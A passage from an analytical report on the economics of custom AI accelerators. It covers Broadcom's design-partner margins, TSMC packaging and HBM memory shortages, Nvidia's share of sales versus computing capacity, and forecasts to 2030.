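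Tan says Broadcom's customers get their computing for less than half the cost of a GPU. He was answering an analyst, Stacy Rasgon, who had divided Broadcom's targets by the capacity its customers plan and got $11–12 billion of revenue per gigawatt. Rasgon compared this with the roughly $40 billion a competitor had suggested. The two amounts probably cover different equipment. The Next Platform roughly estimates that the equipment for a gigawatt of custom chips costs $22 billion, so Broadcom would supply only about half of it. Tan also said that some of the planned capacity might not be ready in time, which would make Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt higher than Rasgon's figure.

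Broadcom also depends heavily on a few buyers. It has six customers for custom accelerators, and by Rasgon's count Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 15 of the 20 gigawatts planned for 2028. The financing platform that paid for Anthropic's first gigawatt is meant to cover more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028.

Broadcom could lose up to about $29 billion on its guarantees for the first gigawatt. Thuener said later deals would have different terms. If they all carried the same guarantee, the total would reach $580 billion, almost six times Broadcom's shareholder equity of $99.7 billion. Part of Broadcom's margin therefore compensates it for a risk that buyers would otherwise bear themselves or pass to lenders by paying a higher interest rate.

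### Replacing a design partner

At a margin of 60%, Broadcom made a gross profit of about $7.5 billion on Google's TPUs in 2025. That is 75 times what Ma and colleagues estimated an in-house manufacturing and testing team would cost Meta each year, so a large buyer seems to have a strong financial reason to do the work itself.

One obstacle is that a new team would have to replace Broadcom's ready-made circuits. Another is the risk of delay. In the late-chip example in the Microsoft section, a one-year delay cost a buyer $3.1 billion on only 200,000 merchant chips' worth of work. Tan says Broadcom has taken TPUs from definition to production without having to redo a design.

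Google's second partner, MediaTek, gives some idea of how much competition can save. Jon Peddie Research puts MediaTek's costs at about 20–30% below those of other partners. On a $12,000 chip, that would save Google $2,400–3,600, between a third and a half of Broadcom's gross profit on it. Some of the difference is because MediaTek does less of the work. It handles the input and output circuits and the arrangements with TSMC, and Google gets more control over the architecture.

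Tan said that Broadcom was shipping the TPU 8i before MediaTek shipped the 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier. He has an interest in the comparison, and the two chips do different jobs, so the 8t may have been harder to design. Still, Google has agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year from Broadcom for several years, so MediaTek has given Google another option without replacing Broadcom.

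Marvell, which helps Amazon with Trainium and has joined the TPU programme, is much smaller than Broadcom. It reported revenue of $2.1 billion for the quarter to November 2025 and a gross margin just under 60%, measured in much the same way as Broadcom's. That margin includes networking chips, so its margin on custom accelerators is probably lower. A buyer that moved to Marvell might pay a smaller mark-up, but it would lose access to the wafers and memory that Broadcom has reserved. Broadcom orders for six customers, which should help it in a shortage because suppliers tend to serve the largest buyers first.

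### How TSMC shares out its capacity

TSMC is paid whether a buyer chooses Nvidia's chips or designs its own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000 for the end of 2026, which would be about nine times the 2023 level, and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Yet Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026.

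Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98–99% of all CoWoS packaging capacity around the start of 2025, but only 83–86% during the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. They had little trouble getting wafers then. By September 2026, packaging was short again, and so were TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

TSMC has reportedly considered raising CoWoS prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Epoch AI estimates that the type of CoWoS packaging used in the B200 costs about $17,000 a wafer, and one wafer holds roughly 15 of the chips. A 20% rise would add about $220 to the cost of a chip that sells for $32,000, and bring TSMC $4–5 billion a year at the capacity expected for the end of 2026.

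The 15 chips from one $17,000 wafer sell for about $480,000. Akimitsu argues that such a bottleneck is dangerous because buyers may lose the input altogether; even a large price rise would barely change the cost of the final product. These figures also suggest that TSMC charges far less for packaging than buyers would pay if they had to bid for it. It has to ration capacity instead, and a company with a large allocation keeps most of the value.

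Nvidia has done best from this rationing. Its share of CoWoS capacity rose from 53% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Chen's supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still held most of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2026, and that Amazon's Annapurna Labs had won more 3-nanometre wafers as it sent TSMC more AI chip designs.

Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging to fall in 2027 (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). It attributes the change to AMD, which needs more packaging for the processors that run AI agents, rather than to the hyperscalers' own chips. Nvidia could still get more wafers with a smaller share. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month. If monthly capacity rose from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers and Nvidia's share fell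 from 58% to 50%, Nvidia would receive about a third more wafers than before.

Buyers are starting to find alternatives for packaging. Intel's rival process, EMIB, joins dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large sheet, and Google has reportedly ordered packaging from Intel. AsiaAI.FYI reports that cloud companies and Nvidia are also turning to the packaging firm Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so the packaging bottleneck could ease sooner than the one in memory. However, Nvidia can use the same alternatives and place larger orders.

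### The memory shortage

Contract prices for DRAM, the ordinary memory used in servers, PCs and phones, rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second, according to Matsuoka. HBM is made from DRAM, so it competes with ordinary memory for the same factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have moved most of their wafer capacity to HBM and server memory. New factories won't add much supply before 2027 or 2028, and SK Hynix's management has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

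Matsuoka estimates that HBM makes up 45–50% of the cost of an accelerator's materials. Epoch AI estimates a higher share, which rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, with a plausible range of 54–73% for the later date. Epoch AI includes memory lost in failed packages and memory that designers have bought but not yet used, which probably explains much of the difference. Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, 50% more than the B200.

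Spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about $20 billion of the increase went to memory makers. TSMC's share of this spending, for dies and packaging combined, fell from 33% to 28%, though the dollar amount rose.

Nvidia took an even larger share of the world's HBM supply than of packaging. Its share of HBM by value rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD together doubled their purchases, from roughly $3.5 billion to $7 billion, while Nvidia's nearly tripled to $24.3 billion. American export controls helped all four by cutting off most Chinese buyers.

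Higher memory prices reduce the advantage of a custom chip. At $12,000 against $32,000, an Ironwood has to do at least 38% of a B200's work to be worth buying. If memory prices doubled and neither seller added a mark-up, each chip would cost $2,900 more, and the threshold would rise to 43%. That wouldn't hurt Google much, but a company with a smaller price advantage has less room to absorb the increase. With Section 2's prices of $42,000 for a custom chip and $68,000 for a merchant one, an extra $10,000 of memory in each would raise the threshold from 62% to 67%.

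China may eventually have its own memory supply. Matsuoka describes LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with 40,960 processors that each have about 32 gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM. The state sets the price of that memory, so it is not exposed to the world shortage. But the machine has only about as much HBM as 6,800 B200s, and the memory is several generations behind the latest from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

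### Margins at each stage

The companies' own accounts and forecasts show where pricing power has grown since 2023.

| Company | Gross margin in 2023 | Gross margin in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 75% (quarter to October) | 74.8% (quarter to October) |
| Broadcom, chip division | about 70% | 67% (quarter to August) |
| TSMC | 54% | 63–65% (its forecast for the first quarter) |
| Micron | –9% (financial year to August) | about 68% (its forecast for the quarter to February) |

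Margins on chip design have stayed level or slipped, while manufacturers' margins have grown. Micron's have recovered most sharply. For every $100 of sales, it spent $109 making its products in 2023, and by early 2026 it expected to spend about $32. SK Hynix made an operating loss in 2023, but its operating profit was 58% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Samsung's chip division also lost money in 2023.

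The comparison exaggerates the change because 2023 was an unusually bad year for memory. But Micron's forecast is well above its 59% margin in financial year 2018, near the peak of an earlier boom. Prices rose further after Micron and TSMC made these forecasts, so their margins later in 2026 were probably higher still.

Most of this would have happened without custom chips. Demand for memory and advanced manufacturing would have risen sharply even if every hyperscaler had bought only from Nvidia, and much of the memory makers' profit comes from servers, phones and PCs. The figures still fit the prediction in Section 2 that a shortage moves profit to the stage of the supply chain with too little capacity. Nvidia has kept its margin, so suppliers have not gained at its expense.

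### Whether the buyers have gained

According to AllMind, SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood server costs Google about 44% less than a comparable Nvidia GB200 server over its working life, including power and other running costs. Outside customers save about 30% after the sellers take their margins. They therefore get about two-thirds of Google's saving, and their suppliers keep the rest.

The first large sales of Google's chips suggest the same pattern. Broadcom agreed to sell about 400,000 Ironwood chips directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion, according to LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*. That is about $25,000 a chip, twice Epoch AI's estimate of what Google pays, though the price probably includes racks and networking.

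Morgan Stanley's forecast of Google's outside sales, also reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, implies a price of $26 billion per gigawatt. Google's 30% margin on that is about $8 billion. If Broadcom supplies $11–12 billion of the equipment at a 62% margin, it would earn about $7 billion. The remaining $11 billion would go to TSMC, the memory makers and the suppliers of everything else in the racks.

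Some buyers may have saved money without installing a custom chip. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it used any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to buy them. Katz's model predicts this bargaining effect. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Kress's statement that every customer pays the same price, unless Nvidia gave the discount in another form, such as an investment on generous terms. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own cost model, and the contracts are private, so it is weaker evidence than a published price cut.

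Google has therefore gained a great deal from designing its own chips, probably more than its suppliers have. Amazon may have gained even more per chip, since its Annapurna Labs does much of the work that Broadcom does for Google. Companies that rent or buy these chips have gained less. All of them still depend on TSMC and the three memory makers, which can raise prices or cut allocations whichever chip a buyer chooses.

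### Moving further upstream

A buyer could try to own the scarce stages too, as Elon Musk plans to do with Terafab, but long-term contracts are a much cheaper way to reduce the same risk. Matsuoka considers securing HBM at a price agreed in advance one of the few ways a newcomer can improve its odds. In his judgement, a newcomer without a plan for memory has a more than 60% chance of a loss, while secure memory, steady work of its own and a start in 2027 would together raise its chance of success from 25% to 45–50%.

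A long-term contract is also a bet on the memory cycle. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $3 billion a year for a fixed amount of HBM. If the shortage continues and the market price doubles, the buyer saves $3 billion a year. If the price halves, the buyer overpays by $1.5 billion a year. With those two outcomes, the contract is worthwhile if the chance of a continued shortage is above one in three.

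Memory prices are most likely to collapse, though, if new factories open just as demand for AI computing falls, when the buyer's own chips would also be earning less.

Memory makers have their own reasons to want such contracts after their losses in 2023. A memory factory can serve any customer, so no single buyer can exploit its owner the way a publisher can exploit the owner of a printing press. The owner worries mainly about the price several years ahead, and a contract or an advance payment can cover that risk without the buyer owning the factory.

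Meta already has a long-term agreement with Samsung, and Matsuoka cites reports that OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme could take up to 40% of the world's DRAM output. Nvidia has made $390 billion of supplier commitments, far more than most custom-chip programmes could offer. If the largest buyers reserve most of the memory supply, smaller designers will have to compete for the rest, and access to memory will become a bigger barrier to entry than the cost of designing a chip.

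Designers can also use less HBM, as Amazon does with the Trainium3SR. Matsuoka suggests combining HBM with cheaper memory, or doing some of the arithmetic inside the memory. Building memory into the processor reduces a buyer's dependence on the memory makers but increases its dependence on TSMC, because that memory takes up space on a TSMC wafer.

Broadcom has moved further up the supply chain than most of its customers. In the 2027 financial year it plans to start making substrates, the boards that sit underneath packaged chips, at its own factory in Singapore. Substrates are also in short supply. Broadcom expected to spend $1.4 billion on plant and equipment in the quarter to November 2026, ten times as much as in the quarter to August 2025, although some of that is for making lasers. Millward reports that Tan expects the factory to relieve part of the shortage. Customers would benefit,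 but they would also have another reason to stay with Broadcom, since a buyer that moved to another partner would have to find its own substrates as well as wafers and memory.

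## The cases compared, and how far the market has moved

The table compares eleven programmes at ten companies. The figure for Google comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and covers only the TPUs that Broadcom shipped. According to Epoch AI, Amazon said in February 2026 that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. In 2025 Counterpoint Research listed ByteDance among Broadcom's likely customers.

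| Programme | Main motive | Start | Volume | Design partner | Outside sales | Share of owner's needs | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU | cheaper inference for its own services | 2013 | about 800,000 chips in one quarter of 2026 | Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell | yes, since 2026 | just under 80% of capacity | growing |
| Amazon, Trainium | lower cost than Nvidia | 2015, bought Annapurna | 1.4 million Trainium2 | Marvell, Alchip | rental; sales from late 2027 | just over half of new AI chips | growing |
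| Microsoft, Maia | cheaper inference for Copilot and OpenAI's models | announced 2023 | perhaps 1 million in 2027 | none confirmed | no | small | Maia 200 in use |
| Meta, MTIA | efficient ranking of ads and posts | first shown 2023 | hundreds of thousands | Broadcom | no | small | in use for ranking; Olympus cancelled |
| Tesla, car chip | running its driving software | in cars since 2019 | over 3 million a year | none known | no | all its cars | in production |
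| Tesla, Dojo | training its driving software | first shown 2021 | small | none known | no | small | closed in 2025, revived for use in space |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | more output from limited power | 2024 | first shipments | Broadcom | planned, through Oracle | almost none | output to rise in 2027 |
| Anthropic | shortage of chips | 2026 | none | not named | no | none | hiring a design team |
| Baidu, Kunlun | price of bought chips | 2011 | 116,000 in 2025 | none known | about 40% of revenue | unpublished | preparing to list its shares |
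| Alibaba, T-Head | cheap inference, later export controls | first chip 2019 | 265,000 in 2025 | none known | mostly rental | unpublished | may list separately |
| ByteDance | scarce Nvidia chips | reported 2024 | at least 100,000 planned for 2026 | Broadcom, by report | none known | unpublished | unconfirmed |

### What the lasting programmes have in common

Each programme that has lasted had a large, steady workload for its chips. Google had speech recognition and search, Meta had the ranking of posts and ads, and Tesla had its cars. Amazon had less work of its own, but it invested in Anthropic, which committed to Trainium in return.

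The owners also controlled the software for that job, or had a customer willing to write it. Money and volume can't make up for missing software, as Meta found when it cancelled Olympus partly for that reason.

Most of these companies spent money for years before their chips were of much use. Baidu set up its team in 2011 and used its chips widely only from 2020. Amazon bought Annapurna almost ten years before Trainium2 reached customers. Google is the exception. Its first TPU took 15 months, but that chip competed with ordinary processors and an ageing GPU. A company starting today has to compete with a new Nvidia generation every year.

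The programmes differ most in how much of their owners' needs they meet, and their age explains only part of the difference. Google and Amazon started early and have gone furthest. Baidu started before both, yet its 2025 output was tiny by comparison because it can't get enough advanced manufacturing capacity. Microsoft started late and still depends on Nvidia for most inference. Tesla met all of one need while meeting almost none of another.

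### Nvidia's share of computing capacity

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the best source for measuring the shift, because it counts chips that companies design for themselves. By its estimates, Nvidia accounted for 65% and Google for 18% of all the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is therefore roughly 4,650 to 4,850. Nvidia and Google contribute 4,549 of that, and the remaining 17% of capacity, mostly from Amazon, AMD and Huawei, adds between about 100 and 290 depending on how it is divided. The index is far above the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market, but far below 7,396, the minimum when one company has an 86% share.

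Much of the fall in Nvidia's estimated share, from 100% in 2022 to 65%, comes from the way Epoch AI built the series. It counts Nvidia's chips from 2022, Google's from 2023 (with a partial count for late 2022), and everyone else's from 2024, although Google had been using TPUs since 2015.

In Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia's estimated share of new capacity drops from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the first quarter of 2024, when the count begins to include AMD, Amazon and Huawei. If the count included only Nvidia and Google in both quarters, Nvidia's share would fall only from 84% to 82%.

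Comparing only those two companies gives a more consistent picture. The last row of the table is approximate because it is calculated by subtraction from the rounded totals for the end of 2025.

| Period | Nvidia's share of the two companies' new capacity | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 79% | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 87% | 13% |
| January to September 2024 | 82% | 18% |
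| October 2024 to December 2025 | about 76% | about 24% |

Google's share fell in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 was very high, and has since recovered. It has nearly doubled from its low point and is about three percentage points higher than at the start of 2023.

Google's share has probably grown further in 2026. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI. There is no matching total for the whole industry, but Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Extrapolating from mid-2024 at that rate gives a world total of 7 to 8.5 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter, so TPUs made up about a quarter of new capacity, up from about a sixth in the second quarter. TPU output jumps when a new generation arrives, so the average of the two quarters,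 about a fifth, is a safer guide than either one.

The count also leaves out any TPUs that came through MediaTek, as well as the custom chips that Microsoft and Meta designed. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes shipments for both OpenAI and Meta as rising.

All of these shares are uncertain. Epoch AI's ranges typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If its TPU estimate were wrong by that much, Google's 24% in the last row of the table could be anything from 17% to 32%. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, and its *Changelog* shows why. In March 2026, after Amazon published a figure, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volume from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, which removed about 4% of the world's estimated capacity. Two months earlier, it had raised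 its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36% after changing its assumptions about which generations Google was making.

H100-equivalents may be becoming a less useful measure of capacity. By that measure, capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the same period, so newer systems are improving in ways that peak arithmetic speed doesn't capture.

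### Where the 86% comes from

Akimitsu attributes the 86% share to analysts' estimates, and an overview on the Chinese site Huxiu puts Nvidia's share at about 90%. Such figures usually measure sales, so they undercount the chips that Google keeps for itself.

Epoch AI's table gives the capacity and approximate cost of each chip, so shipments can be measured by number of chips, total capacity or total cost. The results below cover January to September 2024, the latest period with complete figures for all five designers.

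| Measure | Nvidia's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 61% | about 4,200 |
| Spending, with Google's and Amazon's chips at what they paid for them | 78% | about 6,300 |
| Spending, without Google's and Amazon's chips | 87% | about 7,600 |

The last row almost matches the 86% figure, though that figure is for 2025 and analysts may have calculated it differently. The table uses Epoch AI's older, higher estimate for Trainium2, and using the corrected estimate would raise Nvidia's share of capacity by about two points.

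Nvidia has close to 90% of the market for chips that companies can buy outright, but closer to 60% of the world's supply of AI computing. The gap will shrink as Google sells more TPUs to outsiders, because those chips will start to appear in sales figures. Nvidia's share of sales could then fall even if its share of capacity stayed the same.

### A smaller share of a larger market

Nvidia can lose market share for years without losing revenue. If it supplies 65% of new capacity this year and 50% next year, while the total grows 2.5 times, it would still sell 1.9 times as much computing. It would sell less only if its share fell below 26% in that one year.

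Broadcom's AI revenue rose 221% to $16.7 billion in the quarter to August 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Nvidia's total revenue rose by a much smaller percentage, 103%, in the quarter to October, but that was an increase of almost $59 billion, compared with $11.5 billion for Broadcom's AI revenue.

Nvidia may even be gaining in inference, the market that most custom chips are for. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference. That is possible even while Google and Amazon run more of their inference on their own chips, if demand from everyone else is growing faster.

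### Apple and Intel

Apple's move away from Intel is the best-known case of a large buyer replacing a dominant chip supplier. Apple had designed the processors in its iPhones since 2010. In June 2020 it announced it would put its own chips in its Macs too, and the first models with its M1 chip went on sale that November. It finished the switch in June 2023. Apple had high volume, complete control of the operating system, and software that let old programs run on the new chips.

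Intel's revenue rose from $77.9 billion in 2020 to a record $79.0 billion in 2021, the first full year of Apple's M1 chip. It then fell to $54.2 billion in 2023, and Intel's gross margin dropped from 56% to 40% between 2020 and 2023. Apple's switch to its own chips caused only a small part of this decline. Macs were fewer than one in ten of the PCs sold, and analysts put Apple at a few percent of Intel's revenue. Even at 5%, Apple's purchases would have been about $4 billion, a sixth of the fall in revenue after 2021. The larger causes were a slump in PC sales after the pandemic, customers lost to AMD, and Intel's delays in introducing new manufacturing processes.

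Apple's departure from Intel showed that a laptop chip based on Arm designs and made by TSMC could match or beat Intel's. Microsoft and Qualcomm later brought out Windows laptops with Arm-based chips. But Apple has never sold its processors to other PC makers, so its move gave them no new supplier.

Nvidia is more exposed than Intel was in one way, because Google and Amazon each account for about 9% of its data-centre revenue and losing both would cost it about 18%. But if its other customers increased their spending by 75%, the growth Nvidia expects for next year, its data-centre revenue would still rise by more than 40%. Neither Google nor Amazon has tried to leave Nvidia completely, as Apple left Intel.

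Manufacturing is the main reason to doubt that Nvidia will follow Intel. Intel made its own processors, so when its factories fell behind, Apple could get a better process by going to TSMC. Nvidia already uses TSMC, so a buyer that designs its own accelerator can avoid Nvidia's mark-up but can't get a better manufacturing process than Nvidia's.

### Forecasts to 2030

Bloomberg Intelligence expects Nvidia to keep 70–75% of the AI chip market until 2030, according to TechNews' *科技巨擘紛紛自研晶片！微軟、Google、Meta 全入局，圍攻輝達 AI 霸權* (2026). That would be a loss of 11 to 16 points from today's 86% if the forecast is for share of sales, or a gain of 5 to 10 points from today's 65% if it is for share of capacity. The forecast is more likely based on sales, because analysts usually measure this market that way.

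Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, expects the market for AI accelerators to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030, Huxiu reports. AMD sells accelerators, so she has an interest in a high number. If both forecasts are right and cover the same products, Nvidia would sell about $1 trillion of accelerators in 2030, compared with total revenue of roughly $424 billion this financial year. It would need only about 30% of that market to match this year's revenue.

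The suppliers' targets cover a shorter period but are based on orders and reserved capacity. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in each of the next two financial years. But Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% next year, so Broadcom's share of their combined revenue would rise only from 12% to 13%. The year after, Broadcom's share would rise to about 20% if Nvidia's revenue grew by 25%, but would stay at 13% if Nvidia's revenue doubled. These figures understate custom chips' share of computing, since a dollar buys more computing from Broadcom than from Nvidia, and they omit Trainium.

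The market could shift more in China than elsewhere. Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the cards shipped there in 2025, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect local chips to nearly replace foreign ones. They expect Huawei and Cambricon, which mainly sell their chips to others, to gain most. The forecast depends on export controls and on how many chips Chinese foundries can make, so it offers little evidence about what buyers' own chips can achieve elsewhere.

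### The six predictions

Spengler's argument that removing one of two successive mark-ups lowers prices has the least support. The effect should be largest when factories have spare capacity, and they have had none. Amazon rents out Trainium for less than comparable GPUs, but it has also raised some prices for the older generation. Most buyers have swapped Nvidia's mark-up for Broadcom's, and outside customers for TPUs pay Google's as well.

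Of the arguments for making chips rather than buying them, cost fits the cases best. Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood chip that does 2.3 times the arithmetic of an H100, or about $5,200 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI cites an estimate of $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2, which does about two-thirds of an H100's arithmetic, so Amazon pays about $6,100 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B200 costs under $16,000 per H100-equivalent. These prices leave out networking, power and the difficulty of using the chips well, but the gap is wide.

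The companies with the most steady work moved first, as the formula predicts, and they still buy merchant chips for everything else. Epoch AI estimates that Google's and Amazon's shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue each rose from about 8% in 2024 to 9% in 2025, though it derived these figures partly by fitting them to Nvidia's published totals. Most of the failures also fit the formula. Meta's 2022 chip was too slow for newer models, Olympus lacked software, and Microsoft's Braga was late. Only Dojo clearly had too little volume to justify its design cost.

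**The threat of making chips.** The evidence on discounts is mixed. Nvidia says that every customer pays the same price, yet Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay less than the average customer. SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack of 72 GB200 chips at $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the type of buyer, a difference of about 9%. This difference doesn't show that designing chips earns a discount, because hyperscalers also buy more, and they include Oracle, which has no chip of its own. A lower price for Google than for Oracle on orders of the same size would be better evidence. SemiAnalysis's estimate that OpenAI saved 30% is also only weak evidence of discounts.

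**Hold-up.** Buyers have behaved largely as Williamson, Klein and their successors would expect. They took over chip design and left manufacturing to specialists, with Musk's Terafab as the only serious exception. Google added MediaTek and Marvell as partners after gaining experience with Broadcom. Amazon, which owns its design team, leaves much less profit for Marvell and Alchip than Google leaves for Broadcom, according to Epoch AI. Meta, by contrast, bought Rivos partly to do without Broadcom, then signed an agreement with Broadcom that runs until 2029. Its case suggests that a buyer may see the danger of depending on one partner but lack the staff to avoid it.

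**From tool to product.** Stigler's path from in-house tool to separate industry fits the oldest programmes. Google, Baidu and Amazon have sold chips to outsiders or set a date to do so, while Microsoft and Meta have not. In September 2026 Thomas Kurian said that Google's business selling TPUs was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler rival's, ServerNews reports. Unlike the firms in Stigler's account, however, Google sells mainly for profit and not to spread its design cost. Kunlunxin, which Baidu plans to list, comes closest to the independent specialist Stigler described. Many other companies are trying to become such specialists. Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Huxiu, but none has come near Nvidia's scale.

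**Shutting out rivals.** None of the cases shows a chip owner refusing to supply a competitor. Google sells TPUs to Anthropic, and Amazon has promised OpenAI 2 gigawatts of Trainium, even though each customer's models compete with its supplier's. Google serves its own researchers first, but the chip shortage is enough to explain that. Customers who have built their software around one owner's chip will be easier to exploit once chips are plentiful. Anthropic is better protected than most because it already uses several kinds of chip.
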